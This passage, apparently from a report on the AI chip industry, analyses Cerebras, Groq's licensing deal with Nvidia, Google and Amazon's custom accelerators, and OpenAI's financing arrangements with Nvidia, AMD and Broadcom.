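Fast memory helps much less in training. The training text already exists, so the model doesn't have to generate each token before processing the next. The chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights, so arithmetic usually limits the speed, and GPUs are very good at arithmetic.

Training also needs far more memory. Besides the weights, the system has to store the next correction to each weight and running averages of past corrections. With common methods, all of this takes about 16 bytes per weight, so a model with a trillion weights needs 16 terabytes, enough to fill 84 B200s, 364 Cerebras wafers or almost 70,000 of Groq's first chips. Cerebras avoids this by keeping the weights in a separate memory unit during training and streaming them onto the wafer a layer at a time, but that gives up some of the benefit of having so much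 memory on the chip.

Buyers also take a much bigger risk using a new chip for training than for inference, because a subtle fault can spoil months of training work. An inference customer can start with one rack, or pay for tokens from the startup's own cloud service, and go back to GPUs if the results disappoint. The customer also has less of Nvidia's software to replace.

Cerebras delivered its first systems in 2020, but its founders admit that "the market wasn't ready", and revenue was only $24.6 million in 2022. The company did not open its inference service until August 2024, shortly before models that reason at length before answering made slow generation a much bigger problem. Cerebras still sells systems for training, and it claims that many customers have trained models more than ten times faster on them than on GPUs of the same generation. OpenAI, however, has contracted to buy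 inference capacity.

Other companies have also chosen to focus on inference. Kaohoon International's *Nvidia Licences Groq Chip Technology to Accelerate AI Inference Push* describes Nvidia as dominant in training, while inference has attracted both established chipmakers and newcomers. Inference appeals to them partly because it is growing, and Cerebras cites a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that spending on it will grow more than twice as fast as spending on training infrastructure through 2029.

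Inference chips can also work alongside the chips they compete with. An inference system can process a user's whole prompt at once, so the speed of that stage depends on how fast the chips do arithmetic. It then generates the answer, at a speed that depends on memory. Amazon plans to use its own Trainium3 chips for the prompt and Cerebras systems for the answer, according to Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*. Cerebras has a similar arrangement with AMD, and says that splitting the work this way can raise the output of its systems up to fivefold.

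An established lab can free GPUs for experiments and training by moving queries to a startup's inference chips, as OpenAI does with Cerebras. A new lab gains less from these startups because it must first train a competitive model, and it still needs chips from Nvidia, Google or Amazon to do that.

### Nvidia's licence for Groq's technology

On 24 December 2025, Groq announced that it had granted Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology. Ross, Groq's president Sunny Madra and other staff would join Nvidia. Groq would remain an independent company under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and keep its cloud service running.

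w.media's *Nvidia licenses Groq’s tech for AI inference in US$ 20 billion deal* (2026) gives the price in its title. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts it at $17 billion. Either figure is more than double the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued Groq three months earlier, and at least 34 times the $500 million of revenue that it was aiming for in 2025. Nvidia evidently wanted the design and the engineers more than the existing business, though keeping both away from competitors may have been worth something to it too.

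If Nvidia had bought Groq, it would have had to notify the American antitrust authorities in advance. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires this for most acquisitions of shares or assets above a set value ($126.4 million in 2025). The companies must then wait, usually for 30 days, while the authorities decide whether to investigate further. An exclusive licence can count as buying an asset, but a non-exclusive one normally doesn't, because the owner can still use the technology and license it to others. Hiring a company's employees doesn't count either, since the company doesn't own them.

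A deal that avoids notification can still be illegal, because the Clayton Act forbids any acquisition that may substantially lessen competition. The authorities can sue after a deal has closed, and they can disregard a structure whose purpose was to avoid notification. Other countries may have different rules about which deals they can review. In 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, an AI startup, together with a licence, counted as a merger that it could review, though it then cleared the deal.

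Critics of such deals, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, argue that they give a large company the benefits of a takeover without the scrutiny. When the Groq deal became public, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon suggested that the non-exclusive licence might keep up a fiction of competition. Rasgon's point has some force, because another chipmaker can still ask Groq for a licence but would get the design without the people who know best how to develop it. In March 2026, Nvidia announced a product based on Groq's technology.

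The Justice Department opened an investigation soon after the announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters. Reuters cites a New York Times report based on two unnamed people. The department is examining whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia's spokesperson called the Groq story "a prime example of the American system working as designed" and said it promoted innovation, rewarded entrepreneurs and benefited consumers.

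Part of that reply is hard to dispute. Groq's backers made a large profit, and the prospect of another such payout helps the next chip startup raise money. But if the dominant company offers the best payout, the startups with the best technology are the least likely to stay independent.

Reuters reports that the department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to unwind the deal. In 2025 the maximum fine for failing to notify the authorities of a merger was $53,088 a day, so a full year of fines would total at most about $19 million, or about 0.1% of the deal's price. A fine that small would hardly discourage similar deals, but a ruling that Nvidia should have notified the authorities might.

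### Cerebras and its contract with OpenAI

Cerebras stayed independent, but it depends heavily on OpenAI. Under their December 2025 contract, OpenAI must buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity, which Cerebras will deliver in stages from 2026 to 2028. Each stage runs for three or four years, which OpenAI can extend to five. In January, the press reported that the deal was worth more than $10 billion. By May, Cerebras put it at more than $20 billion for the same 750 megawatts. OpenAI can also buy another 1.25 gigawatts by the end of 2030, which would bring the total to 2 gigawatts.

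At $20 billion, the contract costs $6.7 billion per gigawatt a year if the stages last four years, or $8.9 billion if they last three. Both figures are below the $10 billion to $13 billion that Dwarkesh Patel estimated for the compute OpenAI and Anthropic rent. The comparison makes Cerebras look somewhat cheaper than it is, because $20 billion is a minimum and OpenAI reimburses some data centre costs separately. A gigawatt of wafers also doesn't do the same work as a gigawatt of GPUs.

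OpenAI also lent its supplier Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest to expand production, and it waives the interest on whatever Cerebras repays in computing capacity or hardware. If the contract ends for almost any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay the loan immediately.

OpenAI also received a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for 33.4 million Cerebras shares at a thousandth of a cent each. The shares would cost OpenAI $334 in total and were worth $6.2 billion at the public offering price. OpenAI earned the first 4.5 million by making the loan. It earns most of the rest as Cerebras delivers capacity, and gets the full number only if it buys all 2 gigawatts. The warrant works like a volume discount at the expense of the other shareholders, whose stakes shrink when OpenAI buys its shares.

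The contract also bars Cerebras from selling certain products and services to some named competitors of OpenAI, which the prospectus doesn't identify. Those competitors gain little from another chipmaker if they can't buy its chips. Cerebras acknowledges that such terms may keep it from working with leading AI companies and make it harder to reduce its reliance on a few customers.

Cerebras has always relied on a few customers. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, provided 85% of its revenue in 2024. In 2025, G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a related institution in the same city, together provided 86%. OpenAI is now taking their place. At the end of June 2026, Cerebras had $25.4 billion of contracted work still to deliver, and the OpenAI deal probably made up about four-fifths of it.

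Cerebras has since added Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft as customers. But Wheatley (2026) reports in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* that total orders rose only to $26 billion by the end of September, so concerns that the new deals are small largely remain. Amazon's deal could grow, since Amazon too holds a warrant that pays off only if it buys far more than its first lease covers.

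### The listing and the results since

Cerebras shares began trading on 14 May 2026. The company sold them at $185 each, which valued its 215 million shares at $39.8 billion. Some press reports gave a figure of about $56 billion, which uses the same price but also counts warrants, staff options and other share awards. The shares closed their first day at around $311, which valued the 215 million at about $67 billion. The sale raised $6.4 billion, the most any semiconductor company had raised in a first listing, according to the first-quarter results that Cerebras (2026) published in June.

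| US$ million, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue under accounting rules | 193.4 | 180.1 | 210.8 |
| of which cloud and services | 82.8 | 126.0 | 141.9 |
| of which hardware | 110.6 | 54.1 | 68.9 |
| "Core" revenue | 191.3 | 209.9 | 230.9 |
| Gross margin under accounting rules | 45% | 14% | 20% |

Core revenue, Cerebras's own measure, leaves out data centre costs that customers reimburse and adds back the cost of the warrants, which accounting rules treat as a reduction in revenue. The warrants cost $36.4 million in the third quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Core revenue shows more clearly how fast customers' payments are growing, but it overstates what the business earns for its shareholders, who bear the cost of the warrants.

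Cerebras lost $450.5 million in the second quarter. About $377 million of that was share-based pay, much of it triggered by the listing. The fall in gross margin may matter more. Cerebras had warned investors that the margin would fall because the company must pay for warrants and for opening data centres quickly, before they bring in revenue. Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026) reports that the third-quarter margin of 20% was still far below the 35.7% that analysts had forecast.

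Cerebras has also become much more capital-intensive as it has moved from selling machines to renting them out. In the first half of 2026 it spent $549 million on property and equipment, or $1.47 for each dollar of revenue. It had more than 600 megawatts of data centre space in use or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027, and it planned to more than triple its revenue that year. OpenAI can cancel part or all of its contract if Cerebras delivers capacity late, so construction delays could hurt the company as much as faults in its chips.

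Cerebras's design avoids much of the queue for components. Its chips use neither high-bandwidth memory nor TSMC's advanced packaging, and they are made with an older process than the newest accelerators. Feldman told analysts in November that long waits for GPUs create an opening for the company. But only TSMC makes its wafers. In May, Cerebras warned that it generally had no long-term capacity commitments from suppliers and that larger customers could persuade them to reallocate production. By August it reported that it had secured the wafers it needed to keep growing, but it did not publish the terms.

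Even after the largest listing in its industry, Cerebras is tiny compared with Nvidia, whose latest quarterly revenue was about 550 times that of Cerebras. Cerebras spent 48% of its revenue on research and development in 2025, but that came to $243 million, which Nvidia spends in about three days.

### Money for the other challengers

Chip startups had raised $8.3 billion by April 2026. Nvidia makes that much profit in 12 days at its October rate. The money has gone to quite different designs, as four of the better-known companies show.

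SambaNova sells complete systems for inference. Intel discussed buying it in late 2025 for about $1.6 billion, less than a third of its 2021 valuation. The talks failed, and in February 2026 SambaNova raised $350 million from investors that included Intel.

Tenstorrent, led by the veteran chip designer Jim Keller, uses cheaper graphics memory and licenses its designs to other companies. It raised about $700 million in December 2024.

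Etched gives up more flexibility than either Groq or Cerebras. Its chip runs only transformers, the architecture behind almost all current language models, and would be of little use if developers switched to another one. Investors put about $500 million into the company in January 2026, at a valuation of around $5 billion.

Two former Google engineers founded MatX, which is unusual in designing chips for training as well as inference. It raised $500 million in February 2026 and plans to ship its first chips in 2027. They combine SRAM with high-bandwidth memory, for which MatX will have to compete with Nvidia.

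## Google and Amazon: customers that became chip suppliers

Google and Amazon are among Nvidia's largest customers, and they have also become its strongest competitors. Each first designed accelerators for its own data centres and later let other companies use them. Google began using its TPU (tensor processing unit) internally in the mid-2010s and made it available to cloud customers in 2018. Amazon's Trainium comes from Annapurna Labs, a chip designer that Amazon bought in 2015.

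Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google had a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly five million H100e. TPUs provided about three-quarters of Google's total, according to the paper, while all the other hyperscalers relied mainly on Nvidia. At the same date, Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, held about 500,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, about two-fifths of the compute Anthropic was using.

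TPU output has since grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of two million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total and more than that of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

### How a TPU differs from a GPU

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers. A GPU spreads this work over thousands of small processors, which fetch numbers from nearby memory, calculate, and write the results back. These processors can run almost any program, so part of the silicon goes to circuits that control which instruction runs next. Recent GPUs also contain special units for multiplying tables, so they differ less from TPUs than earlier GPUs did.

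A TPU does most of its work in a grid of simple multipliers called a systolic array. Each multiplier holds one of the model's weights. Input numbers enter at one edge and move one step across the grid at each tick of the chip's clock. When a number arrives, the multiplier multiplies it by the stored weight, adds the result to a running total from the multiplier above, and passes the new total down. Suppose two multipliers, one above the other, hold the weights 2 and 5 and receive the inputs 3 and 4. The first passes down 3 × 2 = 6. The second adds 4 × 5 = 20, and 26 comes out at the bottom. The running total never goes back to memory on the way, and every multiplier in a row uses the same input.

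In the TPU v6e, Google enlarged each grid from 128 by 128 multipliers to 256 by 256, so each input is now used in 256 multiplications. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, credits the larger grid with doubling the chip's peak speed on the same manufacturing process. But a larger grid also leaves more multipliers idle when the data doesn't fit its dimensions. For example, a table 300 columns wide needs two passes through a 256-column grid and fills only 300 of the 512 columns available, so 41% of the multipliers are idle on average.

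Trainium uses the same kind of grid. Both chips rely on a compiler, a program that translates the model into instructions, to plan much of the work in advance. They need less control circuitry than a GPU, but engineers find it harder to get good performance from them on unusual tasks.

Google also connects its chips differently from Nvidia. Each TPUv7, the 2025 design also called Ironwood, has direct links to six neighbours, and optical switches join racks of 64 chips into groups of up to 9,216. Nvidia's comparable groups contain 72 GPUs. The direct links save money on switches, and operators can route around a faulty rack. Faults still make it hard to keep every chip working in the largest groups, so customers use groups of up to a few thousand.

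### What Broadcom does

Google decides what a TPU should do and how its main parts fit together. Broadcom turns that plan into a layout of transistors and wiring that a factory can make, and adds circuits it has already developed, such as the links that carry data between chips. It then orders production from TSMC, tests the chips and sells them to Google at a markup. Amazon's Annapurna Labs gets similar help from Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI.

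Broadcom's customers don't have to build a complete chip company, and Broadcom can reuse its circuits and experience across customers. Its AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in the quarter to July 2026, more than triple that of a year earlier, according to the investor site TIKR. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* says that Broadcom expected $21.7 billion in the next quarter, and that OpenAI and Meta chips were contributing revenue alongside TPUs.

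A company that leaves Nvidia this way pays a smaller margin to its new chip supplier, but often becomes dependent on that supplier instead. Broadcom, for example, has a contract to develop and supply Google's TPUs through 2031, according to Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027*.

### When a custom chip pays for itself

A custom chip, one designed by or for a single large user, saves its owner most of Nvidia's margin on every unit. Against that, the owner must pay for the design and the software, however few chips it needs. The programme breaks even at

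number of chips = design cost ÷ (price of the same computing power from Nvidia − cost of one custom chip)

Epoch AI puts the cost of a TPU v6e at $4,059 and the price of an H100 at $25,000. The v6e has 0.93 times the H100's computing power. Buying that much computing power from Nvidia would cost about $23,250, so Google saves about $19,000 a chip. A Trainium2 costs about $4,000 and has 0.67 times the H100's computing power, so Amazon saves about $13,000 a chip.

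Google and Amazon don't publish their design costs, so the table below assumes a range for one generation of chips, including software. The last column assumes a much smaller saving, because a large customer might negotiate a discount from Nvidia or get less useful work out of its own chip.

| Assumed design and software cost | Break-even at $19,000 saved per chip (TPU v6e) | At $13,000 (Trainium2) | At $5,000 |
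|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 26,000 chips | 38,000 | 100,000 |
| $1 billion | 53,000 | 77,000 | 200,000 |
| $3 billion | 158,000 | 231,000 | 600,000 |

Google received about 173,000 v6e chips in the last quarter of 2024, and Amazon took more than two million Trainium2s in 2024 and 2025. Amazon's volume is above the break-even point even in the most pessimistic case, as are the 800,000 TPUs of a single quarter in 2026. A lab that needs 20,000 chips would fall short of break-even in every case, even though buying them from Nvidia would cost about $465 million. It would also have to pay for a new design every year or two to keep up. Google announced four new TPU systems in 2026 (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*).

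The H100 is an old chip, but the savings on newer chips are of the same order. MEXC's *The AI Chip War Heats Up* (2026), a news item on a cryptocurrency exchange's site, puts TPUs at $10,500 to $15,000 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips at $40,000 to $50,000. Huxiu's lower figure of $30,000 for a top Nvidia chip would reduce the saving to between $15,000 and $19,500.

Patel and colleagues make a better comparison by looking at whole systems, including servers and networks. They estimate that a TPUv7 costs Google about 44% less to own and run than one of Nvidia's GB200s. Its peak speed is about 10% lower, so Google saves roughly 38% on the same peak computing power. At that rate, a chip that costs $1 billion to design pays for itself once it replaces about $2.6 billion of spending on Nvidia systems. A company would need to spend several times that much to make the risk worthwhile, and only a handful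 do.

Even a very large company can fail at designing its own chips. Patel and colleagues describe Microsoft's custom chip programme as struggling. Nvidia updates its designs almost every year, so a custom chip that is late or slow may save nothing.

A lab can get part of the saving without designing a chip by renting TPUs. Patel and colleagues estimate that the rent, even with Google's profit included, can be up to 30% below the cost of a GB200. They put Anthropic's price at $1.60 per chip-hour. Anthropic would then need only 19% utilisation on its TPUs to match the cost per useful operation of a GB300 at 30% utilisation. At 40%, which they think Anthropic can reach, each useful operation would cost about half as much as on that GB300. But Anthropic employs former Google compiler specialists, and a lab without such people may end up much closer to 19%.

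### Outside sales of TPUs and Trainium

Anthropic became the first very large outside customer for TPUs in October 2025, when it agreed to take up to a million. Patel and colleagues estimate that it would buy 400,000 from Broadcom in finished racks for about $10 billion and rent the other 600,000 from Google Cloud for $42 billion. At $1.60 an hour per TPU, the $42 billion pays for about five years of use.

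Anthropic's later commitments are far larger. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) adds up about $400 billion of commitments in Anthropic's share-sale prospectus, roughly half of the company's total for compute. The sum includes $161.2 billion of five-year leases on TPU systems supplied through Broadcom, some of it financed with debt. It also includes $114.5 billion promised to Google Cloud, though the prospectus doesn't specify how much of that is for TPUs. The remaining $125 billion to $150 billion is an estimate for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031.

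Other frontier developers have followed. Meta now uses TPUs to answer users' queries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. New software lets it run models written in PyTorch on TPUs, mostly without rewriting them. Customers of the same inference software previously had to use Google's own framework, JAX. The change makes it easier to move inference off CUDA, but it is weaker evidence that developers will move training, where a switch is riskier.

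OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs, according to The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips*, which cites a single unnamed source and gives no terms. OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to adapt its frontier models to TPUs for both training and inference, as Parekh points out, so the plan seems to go beyond a small trial. Oracle will be the first large rival of Google Cloud to offer TPUs in its own cloud, starting in 2027.

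Google's TPU business had nearly 100 customers by November 2026, according to *Google's AI chip business nears 100 customers* (Rijo, 2026). Google doesn't publish its revenue from these customers. It said only that TPU system sales contributed meaningfully to the growth of Google Cloud, whose quarterly revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion.

Amazon's chip business with outside customers depends more visibly on one of them, Anthropic. In April 2026, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud, covering Trainium chips and up to five gigawatts of capacity, according to *Anthropic's S-1* (Augment). The companies aimed to have one gigawatt of Trainium running by the end of the year. OpenAI also uses Amazon's chips. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, has said that Google's TPU sales are twice those of its nearest hyperscaler rival (ServerNews,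 *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*, 2026). Kurian has an interest in the comparison, and Amazon might measure its own business differently.

Google gains from these sales mainly through the profit on each chip, as Nvidia does. The sales also spread the cost of design over more chips, but that hardly matters at Google's volumes. Even over a single quarter's shipments, a $1 billion design comes to only $1,250 a chip.

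### How much this loosens Nvidia's hold

Google and Amazon have the best alternatives to Nvidia's chips, but Huxiu reports that they still depend heavily on Nvidia and spend a considerable part of their capital budgets on its products. Google had five million H100e of compute at the end of 2025. If three-quarters of that was TPUs, the other 1.25 million or so, mostly from Nvidia, was about as much as Anthropic's entire compute. A cloud company can't easily stop buying Nvidia's GPUs, because many of its customers have written their software for CUDA and would otherwise rent from someone else.

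Custom chips face the same shortages as Nvidia's GPUs, because TPUs depend on the same factories and memory makers. While supply is tight, each extra TPU partly replaces a GPU that Nvidia would otherwise have shipped. The TPU's owner pays less for compute, but the total supply of accelerators grows by less than one chip.

Nvidia can also make it harder for Google to find data centres that will install TPUs. It has invested in many specialised cloud companies, including CoreWeave and Nebius, and Patel and colleagues argue that this gives them a strong incentive not to install competing chips. Google got around this by working with Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company. Google promised Fluidstack's landlords that it would cover the rent if Fluidstack couldn't, and former cryptocurrency miners supplied sites that already had power.

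The threat of switching suppliers has probably saved Nvidia's customers money. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had cut the cost of its Nvidia fleet by about 30% before it installed any TPUs, because Nvidia offered to invest in OpenAI instead of lowering its prices. That figure appears to count the investment as a discount, which overstates the saving because Nvidia gets shares in return. Nvidia's gross margin was still about 75% in October 2026, so competition had not yet forced a general price cut.

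Google and Amazon have weakened Nvidia's hold on the largest labs much more than on the market as a whole. Anthropic can train and serve frontier models on three or four makes of chip, and Google has trained its Gemini models entirely on TPUs. Yet Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year when TPU sales began to grow rapidly. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, says that Google's new inference chip, the TPU 8i, matches or beats Nvidia's Vera Rubin, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Broadcom sells the TPU 8i, so Tan has an interest in praising it, but if customers find the same, Nvidia's hold could weaken further.

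### A supplier that is also a rival

Google sells TPUs to companies whose models compete with Gemini, and Amazon also develops its own models. In a shortage, each has to choose whether to supply chips to its own researchers or to a paying competitor. Ghoshal (2026) reports in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that Google still keeps most of its TPUs for itself.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and "gain insight" into its business that helps them compete, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). For instance, a large order placed a year ahead may reveal when a lab plans its next big training run.

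Google and Amazon also have reasons to treat Anthropic well. They own shares in it, use its models and earn a great deal from renting it computing power. If Google refused to sell, Anthropic could buy from Amazon or Nvidia instead, and Google would lose the revenue without stopping its rival. This protection is weakest when every supplier has sold out, because a refusal would then slow Anthropic down.

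Anthropic's main safeguard is that it can move its work between suppliers. It spent years building software that distributes this work among Trainium, TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, so a delay at one supplier doesn't have to stop all of it. It is also setting up its own data centres with partners that provide the buildings and power. These partners don't build competing models, so they have less use for what they learn about Anthropic. But many of the chips in those data centres will be TPUs, so Anthropic will still depend on Google's designs.

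Limits on ownership also provide some protection. Google accepted a 15% cap on its stake and no voting rights, according to Patel and colleagues. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon's cap is 12% and that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. A supplier without votes can therefore still have considerable influence over a customer that needs its money.

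Google has also announced the TPU 8tx, which isolates a customer's data while processing it. Google is aiming it at banks and other regulated businesses, but a rival lab could also use it to protect its model's weights. Google would still know how many chips the lab was renting and decide how many to offer next year.

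## OpenAI: chips bought through deals with their makers

Unlike Google and Amazon, OpenAI has no older business to pay for its chips. It rents almost all of its compute, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Since autumn 2025 it has also made deals with chip suppliers. OpenAI has agreed to use their products, and they have invested in OpenAI, offered it their own shares or guaranteed some of its payments.

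### Plans larger than OpenAI's income

OpenAI's computing power and revenue each roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, compares the two in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), using annualised revenue, which is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. The figures for computing power are estimates by Epoch AI.

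| End of year | Capacity (gigawatts) | Computing power (H100e) | Annualised revenue (US$ billion) | Revenue per gigawatt (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 100,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 400,000 | 6 | 10 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,700,000 | 20 | 10.5 |

Friar argues that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. But the figures would look the same if OpenAI had rented as much compute as it could pay for from sales and investment. Dwarkesh Patel estimated the rent at $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt a year, so at the end of 2025 OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt covered the rent at best, with nothing left for staff.

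OpenAI's plans go well beyond the $50 billion it was due to spend on compute in 2026. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI internally forecast capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027 and gave investors a target of 30 gigawatts by 2030 in a memo. Nvidia estimates total spending per gigawatt at $50 billion to $60 billion, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026). At that price, 30 gigawatts would cost $1.5 trillion to $1.8 trillion.

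Much of this capacity is not yet operating. OpenAI announced in April, in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), that it had already secured more than 10 gigawatts in the United States, a goal it had set for 2029. But outside forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May put OpenAI's working capacity at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

A company that loses money can't easily borrow on this scale. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, which would mark it as a fairly safe borrower (Hoffman, 2026, *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen*). Chip suppliers have a reason to help because labs need to raise money to order chips. The table separates what OpenAI and three suppliers had signed or completed by late 2026 from what was still a plan, an option or a conditional promise.

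| Supplier | Signed or completed | Planned, optional or conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 billion stake in OpenAI; guarantee of up to $105 billion for 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio | Support for another 3.75 gigawatts there; up to about $600 billion of Nvidia compute through 2030 |
| AMD | Agreement for up to 6 gigawatts; MI450 shipments begun | Up to 160 million AMD shares for OpenAI |
| Broadcom | First custom chip designed and tested | Large-scale deployment; about $30 billion of debt to pay for chips |

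### Nvidia's letter of intent, investment and guarantee

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent, a plan that usually isn't binding. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025) quotes a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's side of the deal involved "millions of Nvidia chips".

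Nvidia never made the full $100 billion investment. By February 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was calling it "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). Nvidia instead put $30 billion into a $122 billion funding round, which OpenAI completed in March. The round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so Nvidia's money bought about 3.5% of the company.

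In August 2026, Nvidia offered OpenAI credit support as well as cash. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build and own a data centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. According to Nvidia (2026), the chipmaker is supporting the financing of the land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 gigawatts, and in return the site will use only Nvidia chips. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. The campus will not ease OpenAI's current shortage, since the first 800 megawatts are due in 2028 and later phases need new power plants.

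Dina (2026) explains the guarantee in *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*. Nvidia has to pay only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must then try to find another tenant at the same rent and, if that fails, try to sell the site. Nvidia covers the remaining shortfall, up to $105 billion in total. OpenAI has agreed to repay whatever Nvidia pays, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

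Dina describes this as a guarantee of the buildings' value, not of the rent. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes broader support, covering defined portions of the lease and power payments as well as part of the site's value. The guarantee takes effect in phases between 2028 and 2030, as the data centres open, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

OpenAI will have to pay for the chips separately, because the guarantee doesn't cover them. Nvidia expects each generation of its systems at the site to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. At a 75% gross margin, it would make $112 billion to $150 billion of gross profit on one generation, more than the largest possible payout under the guarantee. The guarantee is therefore a good bet for Nvidia if OpenAI fills the site even once, but a bad one if OpenAI fails after the buildings open and before it has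 bought most of the chips.

Investors disliked the first version. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day when the press reported in July that the company might guarantee as much as $250 billion.

### AMD's offer of its own shares

Nvidia paid cash for OpenAI's shares, whereas AMD promised OpenAI shares in AMD. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs and in return received a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. AMD planned for installation of the first gigawatt, made up of MI450 chips, to begin in the second half of 2026.

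OpenAI earns the shares in stages that depend on how many chips it has bought, AMD's share price, and technical and commercial conditions, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). The last stage requires a share price of $600. AMD's shares closed at about $484 on 3 November 2026, shortly before a sharp fall in AI shares. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $77 billion, and OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for them.

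OpenAI could sell these shares and spend the proceeds on more chips. As with the Cerebras warrant, the supplier's other shareholders bear the cost, but they have some protection because OpenAI gets nothing unless it buys chips and the share price rises.

By 26 September 2026, OpenAI had not earned any shares under AMD's warrant, but AMD recorded a $1.1 billion charge that quarter for the warrant and a similar one it had given Meta. AMD had begun shipping the MI450 by early November.

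Later that month TensorWave, a small cloud company, announced that it would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD-powered capacity for six years. That is about 8% of the 6 gigawatts in the OpenAI-AMD plan, though the companies have not disclosed whether it counts towards that total, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026). TensorWave has only 35 megawatts installed today and will deliver the first of the new capacity in 2027.

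### Broadcom and the Jalapeño chip

OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025 that they would deploy 10 gigawatts of custom chips by the end of 2029. In June 2026 they unveiled the first chip, Jalapeño, which OpenAI designed for inference. Broadcom has much the same role as it does with Google's TPUs, and the electronics manufacturer Celestica contributes the boards and racks. OpenAI (2026) planned the first deployment for the end of 2026.

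OpenAI says its first chip took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design is sent to the factory. SemiAnalysis puts the time at about 16 months, counting from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. Either is very fast for a first chip.

OpenAI tested Jalapeño on three open-weight models and reported that it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the systems it was compared with. If that holds in everyday use, a gigawatt of Jalapeño chips could replace 1.5 to 1.9 gigawatts of other chips, which is valuable when power is scarce. SemiAnalysis found that, on several open-weight models, Jalapeño beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip the firm had been able to test. This is good independent support, although the tests may not have included rivals' newest chips. The results don't apply to training, for which OpenAI still needs other suppliers.

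Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of OpenAI's Jalapeño chips, according to The Decoder, and Huxiu reports that OpenAI may let other companies use them too.

Broadcom, too, may help pay for the chips it supplies to OpenAI. It has reportedly held talks on raising about $30 billion of debt for the purchase, according to *The AI race may be decided by financing* (Brady, 2026).

### What happens when a supplier funds its own sales

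Suppose a chip supplier pays $10 billion for a stake in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on the supplier's chips. At Nvidia's gross margin, those chips would cost $2.5 billion to make. If demand holds, the lab earns enough from its users to buy another $10 billion of chips, and the supplier's stake rises in value to $15 billion. If demand fails, the lab orders no more chips and the stake falls to $1 billion. The table leaves out taxes and overheads.

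| Supplier's position, US$ billion | After the first sale | Demand holds | Demand fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue from the lab | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Change in cash | −2.5 | +5 | −2.5 |
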